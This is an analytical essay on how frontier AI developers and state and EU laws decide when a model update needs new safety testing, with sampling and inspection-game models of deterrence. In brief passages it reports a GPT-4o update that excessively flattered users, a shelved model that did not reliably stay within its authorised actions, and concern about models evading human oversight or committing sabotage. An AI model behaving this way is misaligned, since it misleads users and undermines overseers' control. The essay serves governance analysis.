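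A rule that requires new tests when an update makes a model more capable is circular, because the developer can't be sure that it has until it tests the update. Google DeepMind therefore runs "early warning evaluations", which raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner (Google DeepMind, 2025, in a later addition to its announcement of version 3). A nuclear plant owner does something similar when it screens every change and evaluates only a few. The method works if the developer runs the early warning evaluations on every update.

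According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but says the governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement.

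Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in each of three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm and also needs adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has released and, "in some cases", to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

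OpenAI decides for itself which capability level a model has reached. In August 2026, it said it had determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability.

Meta's own preparedness, alignment and security teams tested its Muse Spark model under the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework and reported the results in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta said at launch that they had tested the model both before and after adding safeguards. This should make later updates easier to assess. If Meta changes only a filter, the results for the model without safeguards still hold, and only the tests with safeguards need repeating.

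Muse Spark also has a "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. According to *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a page on the minor reference site systems-analysis.ru, Meta published a separate safety report on this mode in June 2026. If so, Meta treated a new way of running a model as a change worth assessing separately. But Meta had introduced the mode in April and was releasing it gradually, so some users may have had it before the report came out.

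| Developer | What sets off an assessment | Who decides | What it records or publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 3–6 months; a release "significantly more capable" than those analysed; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, with some redactions; system cards |
| xAI | At least once a year; "may" test an updated model | Nobody named | Results "will be documented" |
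| Google DeepMind | First external deployment; a meaningful jump in capability | An internal governance body | A written safety case |
| OpenAI | Deployment of a covered model, "in some cases" internal | OpenAI, as with Astra | Announced its finding on Astra |
| Meta | Thresholds in its own framework | Meta | A public report on Muse Spark |

Only Anthropic and xAI commit themselves here to a fixed maximum interval, and xAI's is at least twice as long.

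### What happened to the numbers

Anthropic once used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. From October 2024, it had to assess a model that reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or one that had accumulated six months of improvements since its main training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both would reach the fourfold threshold.

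The rule had gaps. Giving a model a web browser uses no training compute, so only the six-month limit would have triggered new tests. Estimating efficiency also takes judgement, but an outsider with access to the training records could have checked most of the calculation.

The time limit was originally three months. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days late. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay produced better tests, and that it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Leaving these out could make a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

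Anthropic's case for the longer interval is reasonable, since a thorough test twice a year may well reveal more than a hurried one every quarter. Still, Anthropic had broken its own rule by a small margin and responded by relaxing it. Nuclear plant owners can't relax their rules, because the NRC writes them.

Anthropic's current policy, rewritten in February 2026, contains neither the fourfold threshold nor the six-month testing rule. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and the phrase "significantly more capable" replaces the compute threshold. The new trigger is more closely tied to risk, because a model can become more dangerous without much extra computing. However, it is much harder to enforce, because people outside the company can't easily tell whether Anthropic has misjudged what is significant, whereas anyone who knew the dates could tell that it had missed a three-month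 limit.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It publishes a list of changes with each revision, so outsiders can at least see when the threshold has changed.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. In a review the following month, the company wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it.

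The framework that OpenAI had revised earlier that month would not have helped much. Flattery is not one of its three tracked areas, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI had decided to handle even the risk of persuasion outside the framework. Someone could have applied the framework correctly, found no new ability to make weapons or attack computers, and concluded that the update was small, although it was a large change for the people who talked to the model.

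The launch decision shows some commercial influence, because what users like in a short trial also brings them back. But a company has good reasons to ask whether people like its product, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knew the update was harmful. The testers with doubts had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. Similarly, a Boeing engineer asked a good question about MCAS's single sensor but had no test result to go with it.

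### Fewer refusals in Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, at the start of September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), the updates were designed to cut costs and to make the models refuse fewer requests on safety grounds.

Neither aim is to make the model more capable, so an update that pursued only these aims would not set off Anthropic's main trigger. Yet a model that refuses less may be more dangerous even if it has no new capabilities. A developer can reduce refusals by making the model better at recognising harmless questions, or by letting it answer more of the risky ones. The second method resembles the FDA's first example, in which the maker of a surgical robot loosened a safety limit. Users might not notice which method the developer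 had used.

Anthropic's policy addresses this through its safeguards. The company promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. These promises are reasonable, but Anthropic measures the robustness itself, and the report can come months after the change.

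The August Risk Report did not have to cover the new versions as public models, because the public could not yet use them. The next report is due between November 2026 and February 2027 on Anthropic's timetable. A useful account of these updates would give, for each version, the share of dangerous requests it answers, measured on the same set of questions, and the share of harmless requests it refuses. If only the share of harmless requests refused had fallen, Anthropic could reasonably carry over many of its earlier results.

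### Does commercial pressure decide?

Developers openly make some of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. OpenAI took a similar position in April 2025, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases high-risk AI* (2025).

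The argument has some merit, because a careful developer that falls far behind loses influence over how others behave. But it is also convenient for any company that would rather not stop. A medical device maker, by contrast, can't defend its monitor to the FDA by saying that a competitor's has a slower alarm.

Critics see a pattern in Anthropic's recent decisions. One of them, Nathan Calvin, wrote a list, reproduced by the blogger thezvi, that includes Anthropic ending its unconditional commitments to slow down and spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions that point the other way, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions very aggressively. He added that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of those too. Neither list can establish why the company acted, and few of the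 items concern testing updates.

Better evidence comes from cases where a developer did more than its rules required or stopped work at its own expense. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published the report anyway. EASA wants aircraft firms to treat doubtful classifications in the same way, though Anthropic had no agency to consult.

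OpenAI has also accepted delays. After it found that its Astra models might have critical cyber capability, it kept many of its own Astra projects paused until they met stricter security requirements, and moved safety work to the new systems first. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Judging by its name, the model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently not assumed that the earlier model's test results would carry over.

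These decisions are evidence that developers do not always put the release first. However, they all concern powerful models that the company already considered risky and that outsiders were watching. A developer is more likely to under-classify a modest update that nobody has flagged, when the tests would take two weeks and the product team wants to release it within days. A developer that would stop the release of a dangerous flagship model might still skip those tests, and the public record would not show whether it had run them.

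Commercial pressure may be growing, as Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before the sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have preferred to wait. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, nevertheless criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

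### Who knows the model best?

Developers can credibly claim to know their own models well, because they have the training data, unreleased versions and the results of failed experiments, and can test a model with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic also argues that its most accurate tests change too often for even its own board to approve them in advance. A regulator with a fixed list of tests could well be testing for outdated risks.

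The FAA makes the same argument for delegating to aircraft engineers, who know their technology best. The argument is probably stronger for frontier AI because the technology changes faster, but it has the same weakness, as Boeing's handling of MCAS showed. Developers may also know less about their models than the argument assumes, since OpenAI discovered how the flattering version of GPT-4o behaved with the public only after releasing it.

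Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy goes further and recommends that third parties determine which developers must provide a risk analysis and whether the analysis is good enough. It adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release. Someone would then have to decide when an update no longer fell within the category.

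## What do AI laws say about who classifies a model update?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. None of the laws defines the phrase. The developer decides first whether an update counts as a substantial modification, and a large developer writes its own criteria. The European Union gives developers more specific criteria, but developers still apply them to their own updates first.

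### California lets the developer draw the line

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report, which can be a system card, gives basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. A "large frontier developer", defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

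A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a report. The legislature therefore left large developers to choose the criteria as well as apply them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide when one is due.

SB 53 does not require any official to approve a developer's procedure for classifying changes, whereas the FAA approves an ODA holder's procedure in advance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could classify updates under a looser test for almost a month before outsiders saw that test.

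The case for this design is that the major developers already had safety frameworks, and that a definition written into law in 2025 might have been out of date by 2027. But the legislature found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. If each company sets its own threshold, two companies can make the same change and both may comply with the act even if only one reports it.

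The act does set a numerical threshold for which models it covers, and later training counts toward it. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and then used another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the act. Once the act covers a model, however, no amount of further computing automatically makes an update substantial.

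By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. The same check would be useful for "substantially modified", but the department doesn't have to review that phrase.

### Who could challenge the developer's answer?

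Suppose a large developer's framework treats a model as substantially modified when its score on tests of dangerous knowledge rises by a tenth. The company then retrains the model to refuse fewer chemistry questions, and users can now get answers they could not get from the old version. The retraining adds no chemistry knowledge, so the score stays the same and the company publishes no report.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and only against a large developer. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could argue that the chemistry update was substantial in the ordinary sense, regardless of the company's framework. A court might agree, but the company would reply that the legislature had asked it to explain how it decides whether a change is substantial, and that it had followed its explanation.

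The Attorney General would have an easier case against a company that ignored its own test, because failing to follow its own framework is a separate violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a company promises a report whenever a score rises by a tenth, a missing report clearly breaks that promise, but it is almost never clear that a company has broken a promise to "consider all relevant factors."

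The Attorney General would also have to find out about the update. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it decided against a report, so an investigator may have no equivalent of a device maker's "letter to file" to request. An employee might be a better source. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act. A safety tester who thought the chemistry update needed a report would probably qualify. The programmer who made the update might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

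A developer has less to gain from under-classifying a change under the act than a device maker does, because a transparency report, unlike a 510(k), needs no approval and can be published on the day of release. The act also does not require new tests after an update. The report summarises the assessments carried out under the company's framework, so if the framework required none, the company could perhaps truthfully write that it had run none. Few companies would want to publish that statement, which is a reason to require it but may also lead a company to call the update minor.

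None of this applies to models that only the developer's own staff use. For those models, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The summary need not include an internal update that the developer never assessed.

### New York can write more specific rules

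New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's wording for which updates need a report. Unlike California's act, it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it identifies these updates, which might help the state object to a vague framework.

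A more important difference is that New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. DIGIT could probably define "substantially modified", or make large developers send it a quarterly list of the updates they decided not to report, as ODA holders sent the FAA a list of certain design changes, but it doesn't have to do either.

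DIGIT will also have technical help from a new centre at Binghamton University, which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's staff could object to a criterion that ignores refusals, as in the chemistry example. To check whether a company had applied a good criterion properly, they would need to see its decisions about particular updates, which the act does not require it to file.

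Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before it can begin enforcing the act.

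Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does neither. California's SB 53 also leaves out the annual third-party audits included in an earlier bill, SB 1047, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

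Some New York legislators want to bring audits back. Their bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would require developers to undergo an annual outside safety audit and have a senior officer certify their filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The maximum fines would stay at $1 million and $3 million but apply for each day of a violation. Daily fines would suit misclassification well, because a wrongly classified update may stay in use for months. Certification would help less, since a company that reports nothing about an update has no filing for the officer to sign.

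### Would an Illinois auditor see a decision not to re-test?

Illinois passed its law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the other two and that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That standard includes the undefined phrase. SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of each large developer from 1 January 2028.

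The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers both frameworks and transparency reports. To check whether any transparency reports are missing, the auditor has to look at updates for which the company published none. The company must give it access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, so the auditor could ask for a list of the year's updates and the reasons for each decision about whether to publish a report.

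The company may not have such a list, because the Illinois act doesn't require one either. An auditor could piece together the history from release logs and test results. It could also use its report, which must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, to criticise the lack of records. How far an auditor goes will probably depend on what the profession comes to regard as good practice, and there is little auditing practice so far.

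Decisions not to re-test are harder for an auditor to check than decisions not to publish. The auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework after a certain kind of update, but if the company promised none, it has broken no promise by skipping them. In the chemistry example, an auditor would find that the company had measured the model's knowledge, compared the score with its threshold and followed its procedure. The auditor might think the threshold foolish, but its main task is to check compliance.

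The company may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable when the files could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but comparing hundreds of updates without taking notes would be hard.

The auditor can't fine the company or stop a release, and because the audit is yearly, an update could be in use for many months before anyone outside the company examined it. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even if these officials ask for the report, the company may omit trade secrets and security details from the copy it gives them. Redactions could therefore hide the facts the Attorney General would need to challenge a classification.

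The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

The audit could also become narrower. Illinois must designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of the state act. A designated rule must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, but the act doesn't mention audits of how the developer classifies updates. Such an audit could more easily miss an update that the developer had never assessed.

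### European criteria, applied by the provider

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

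Under the Code, a provider gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power while the model is answering, and serious incidents. Some of these leave the model's weights unchanged, and the American laws don't clearly cover changes of that kind.

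If a provider's own change requires it to update the report, it must complete a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the changed model in the EU. This is stricter than SB 53, which requires only publication and does not define the modifications that trigger it. But in the EU, too, the provider decides whether the change has materially undermined its earlier reasoning.

The Code also lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The provider has to conclude three things:

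- It foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmark tests, apart from a negligible margin.
- It knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The provider of a top model can also skip the report update normally due at least every six months. These exemptions avoid repeating expensive tests, but they also let a provider excuse itself from outside evaluation.

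The chemistry update would pass the benchmark condition because it adds no knowledge to the model. It should fail the condition on safeguards if the company realises that the new version refuses fewer dangerous questions. A company that had measured only refusals of harmless questions might miss this.

The Commission can examine such a judgement more thoroughly than any of the three American states can. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough to establish compliance, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. Officials who doubted that two versions were equally safe could run the same tests on both, without having to accept the provider's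 benchmarks. But they would first need a reason to investigate, and they may not have one if the provider considers the update immaterial.

| Law | Wording of the threshold | First decider | Reviewer | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Substantially modified" | Developer | Attorney General | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Substantially modified" | Developer | DIGIT; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation (large developers only) |
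| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | "Substantially modified" | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation (large developers only) |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk justification "materially undermined"; "similarly safe or safer" for lighter treatment | Provider | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |

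## How much checking does it take to catch or deter wrong classifications?

An auditor in Illinois who obtains a list of an AI developer's updates will have to decide how many to examine. The number depends on whether she wants to find out if the company misclassifies changes or to make misclassification unprofitable. Simple formulas can calculate it for either aim, though real inspections only partly meet their assumptions. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a cited source.

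### Sampling a large number of decisions

Suppose a medical device maker has written several thousand letters to file, and a share q of them wrongly conclude that a change needs no new clearance. An inspector picks a letter at random. If it is wrong, she recognises the error with probability s. Her chance of finding an error in that letter is therefore q × s, and her chance of finding none is 1 − qs. If she reads n letters, she finds nothing in any of them with probability (1 − qs)^n, so her chance of finding at least one error is:

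1 − (1 − qs)^n

If 5 per cent of the letters are wrong and she never misses an error, she must read 59 letters to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half the errors she reads, she must read 119.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed if she recognises every error | Files needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
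| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The total number of letters hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A regulator learns about as much from reading 59 letters out of 30,000 as from reading 59 out of 3,000, so sampling takes little work even when the firm is large.

The hardest number to know is s, the chance that an inspector recognises an error in a file she reads. An inspector who reads 59 letters and finds nothing wrong may report that she is 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. But if she recognises only half the errors, her chance of finding one when 5 per cent of letters are wrong was 78 per cent. She can't discover this from the letters she passed. At San Onofre, the inspectors' sample included the steam generator evaluation, and they found nothing wrong with it. A regulator could estimate s by giving its inspectors some files with known mistakes.

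The FDA's *Sampling Plans*, the set of tables accompanying its *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999), is a little more cautious. An investigator needs 72 records without a fault to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The formula gives 97.5 per cent confidence for 72 records, so the table probably uses a two-sided confidence interval. For a life-supporting device, the investigator may prefer the stricter table, which requires 107 records. The FDA adds that no violation is acceptable, however rare. Its examples are production records. These are easier to mark right or wrong than an argument about whether a change "could significantly affect" safety, so s is probably lower for letters to file.

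Nuclear inspectors have worked with smaller samples. A 2016 NRC procedure, which the agency now lists as a past procedure, required them to review at least 18 of an owner's decisions under 50.59. The NRC expected this to take 86 to 106 hours. If 5 per cent of the decisions were wrong, inspectors who recognised every error they saw would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one in 18 random files, and inspectors who recognised half would have a 37 per cent chance. At the same pace, reviewing 59 files would take roughly 280 to 350 hours.

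Inspectors can save a lot of work by picking the changes that matter most for safety, as NRC inspectors do. If 15 per cent of borderline decisions were wrong, an inspector who never missed an error and read only borderline files would need to read 19 instead of 59. But a firm that learned which files she reads could describe a doubtful change as routine maintenance to avoid inspection.

Finding some errors also doesn't correct the rest. If 100 of 2,000 letters are wrong, an inspector who reads 59 and misses nothing will find about three of the errors on average. The changes described in the other 97 or so will stay in use unless she makes the company go back through its files.

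### Forty updates

Now suppose an AI developer released 40 updates in a year and misclassified two. The earlier formula is only approximate here, because each update the inspector checks noticeably reduces the number left. If she checks 10 at random, the chance that the first misclassified update is among the 30 she doesn't check is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is also unchecked is 29/39. She therefore has about a 56 per cent chance of missing both and a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise her chance of finding at least one to 95 per cent, she has to check 31 of the 40, even if she never overlooks an error in the updates she checks.

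If only one update is wrong, her chance of finding it equals the share she reads, so she needs to read 38 and might as well read them all. The FDA similarly tells its investigators that they may review every record when there are about thirty or fewer. Reading every update makes the most sense when the changes are large, since one missed error could do more harm than hundreds of trivial ones. A developer that counts every edit to a model's standing instructions may have thousands of changes a year, and sampling makes more sense for the small ones.

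Even an inspector who read everything would miss both wrong updates a quarter of the time if they recognised only half the errors. A second reviewer who was equally good and made independent mistakes would raise the chance of finding at least one from 75 to 94 per cent. The second reviewer would add much less if both overlooked the same things, as two people with the same training may well do.

### When does under-classification pay?

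Let G be what a developer gains by treating a large update as small. Someone outside the company reviews the decision with probability p and recognises the error with probability s, and the company then loses F. On average it loses p × s × F, so a company that cares only about money will under-classify unless:

p × s × F > G

If the chance of review is 2 per cent and the inspector recognises half the errors, the company faces a 1 per cent chance of detection. To outweigh a gain of $10 million, the penalty F must therefore exceed $1 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not outweigh this gain even if detection were certain. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, it would deter only gains below $10,000. In the EU, where the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, a company with turnover above about $33 billion could face a penalty of more than $1 billion if the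 Commission imposed the full amount.

A fine is only part of F. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for data regulation and adds the firm's other losses to the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an AI company that has to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. If an auditor finds that the company hasn't done this, it pays a fine and must do the removal, which makes the model less useful. For a misclassified update, the equivalent would be running the missing tests and perhaps withdrawing the product. The company might also lose customers, but only if they heard about the misclassification.

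If all these losses came to $100 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 10 per cent. An inspector who recognises half the errors would then have to review more than one update in five. That is a lot of checking, but it is more realistic than a billion-dollar fine for one update.

This formula lets the company keep its gain even when the inspector catches it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses a condition in which a detected violator gets only the penalty. The penalty must then exceed $990 million instead of $1 billion if the chance of detection is 1 per cent, and $10 million instead of $20 million if it is 50 per cent. Taking away the profit from a misclassified update therefore deters much more when inspectors are already likely to find it.

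Both conditions also assume that the company knows its chance of detection, considers only the average outcome and always pays the penalty once the inspector finds the error. Probably few companies do this calculation for each update. iRhythm, for instance, seems to have believed its own classification. A large penalty can still persuade such a company to take more care, perhaps by asking for a second opinion, but it won't help a team that hasn't noticed it made a change.

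Repeated audits raise the chance of detection. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. Her chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three. The second figure assumes that the deficiency remains for all three years and that the results of the audits are independent. But an auditor who misunderstands a rule will probably misread the same file the next year, and people would be using the misclassified update in the meantime.

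In the book's example, inspecting 16 controls instead of 8 would raise the three-year figure to 95 per cent, while perfect detection would raise it only to 78 per cent. The book nevertheless concludes that better detection or better targeting matters more than extra auditors. That may be true when cost is considered, since the book argues that automated checks can improve detection almost for free.

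### If the company can predict the inspector

So far, p has been a fixed number. In practice, the company and the inspector each react to what the other does. Game theorists call models of this situation inspection games. An early paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), examines how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should use them, for example on the output of an arms factory or on earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

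In the simplest example, a train fare is €3 and the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60. If inspectors check more than one passenger in twenty, dodging the fare costs more on average than paying it. But if everyone pays, the transport company is wasting money on inspectors, and if it withdraws them, people stop paying, so neither side can settle on one predictable action. Avenhaus derives an equilibrium in which the company checks passengers at random with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, here 5 per cent. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.50, one passenger in forty dodges the fare.

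If the fine doubles, half as many checks are enough to keep passengers indifferent between paying and dodging, so a company that wants to save money will halve them. Dodging still falls in this example because the company keeps the fines, which makes each check more worthwhile. If the fines went to someone else, the higher fine might not reduce dodging at all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. A larger penalty lowers the audit rate in equilibrium, while compliance depends on the auditor's own payoffs. A legislature that raises fines should therefore also protect the inspection budget.

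A regulator can avoid much of this problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance and choosing the cases at random. It can announce the rate as long as nobody knows which cases will be chosen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to firms that may break the rules several times and can see when the inspector comes. If detection ends the game without a further penalty, the inspector should make every possible schedule equally likely. With three visits in twelve months, for example, she would choose at random among the 220 possible sets of three months.

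However, if the number of visits is fixed at three a year and all three happen by May, the firm knows that it is safe until the end of the year. In von Stengel's model with an announced random schedule, the firm obeys the law while inspections remain, then violates it once they run out. He suggests, as one possible extension, fixing an overall frequency instead of a number of visits. The inspector could then give each month a one-in-four chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits. She would still make three visits a year on average, but the firm would never know that the year's last visit had happened. The regulator would need spare staff for years with more than three visits.

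Evidence from air pollution suggests that people exploit predictable checks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. Using thirteen years of satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found only 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, but the gap exceeded 7 per cent in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, which had the most to lose from a bad reading. There was no such gap around sites that measured pollution every day, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

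Daily monitoring cost only about twice as much as monitoring one day in six, though it covered six times as many days. According to 1993 EPA figures that Zou cites, the annual cost per site was about $41,000 for daily monitoring and $21,000 for one day in six. Reviewing every update might also cost less than one would estimate by scaling up the cost of reviewing a sample, because a reviewer who already understands a model needs less time for each further file.

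*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models an employer who fires an employee if an inspection catches him shirking. Periodic inspections work best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random inspections work best when effort mainly delays breakdowns. Careful classification is closer to the second case, although few regulators can match the penalty of dismissal by closing a firm over one wrong classification.

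Random selection also gives no protection if the firm controls what goes on the list. Dresher warned that someone might tamper with the items before the inspector draws her sample. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors seemed to stop recording on days when the authorities expected bad air. Similarly, an update that an AI developer left off its register would have no chance of being reviewed, however much of the register the inspector read.

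### Twenty updates of 4 per cent

An inspector who has a complete list of changes and makes no mistakes can still miss a large change if it arrives in small steps. Suppose a tested model solves 20 of 200 tasks that would help someone break into computer networks, and the developer's rule requires new safety tests when an update raises this score by more than 5 per cent. Each of the next twenty updates raises it by 4 per cent. Every classification is correct under the rule, so q is zero and no amount of sampling will find an error. But together the updates multiply the score by about 2.2, and the model now solves about 44 of the tasks.

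This calculation assumes that every update raises the score. The total would be smaller if some updates lowered it, but developers mostly try to make their models more capable, so other updates are unlikely to cancel out gains in an ability such as programming.

Each step would also be hard to detect on its own. The first update adds less than one task to the score, which could easily be luck, whereas nobody would attribute a rise from 20 to 44 to chance. The developer could avoid this problem by counting earlier changes too, as the FDA and the FAA do. If it had to repeat its tests once the total increase since the last full round passed 25 per cent, the sixth update would trigger them, because six increases of 4 per cent compound to about 27 per cent. The sixth version would then become the new baseline, and the twelfth and eighteenth updates would trigger the next two rounds.

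## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

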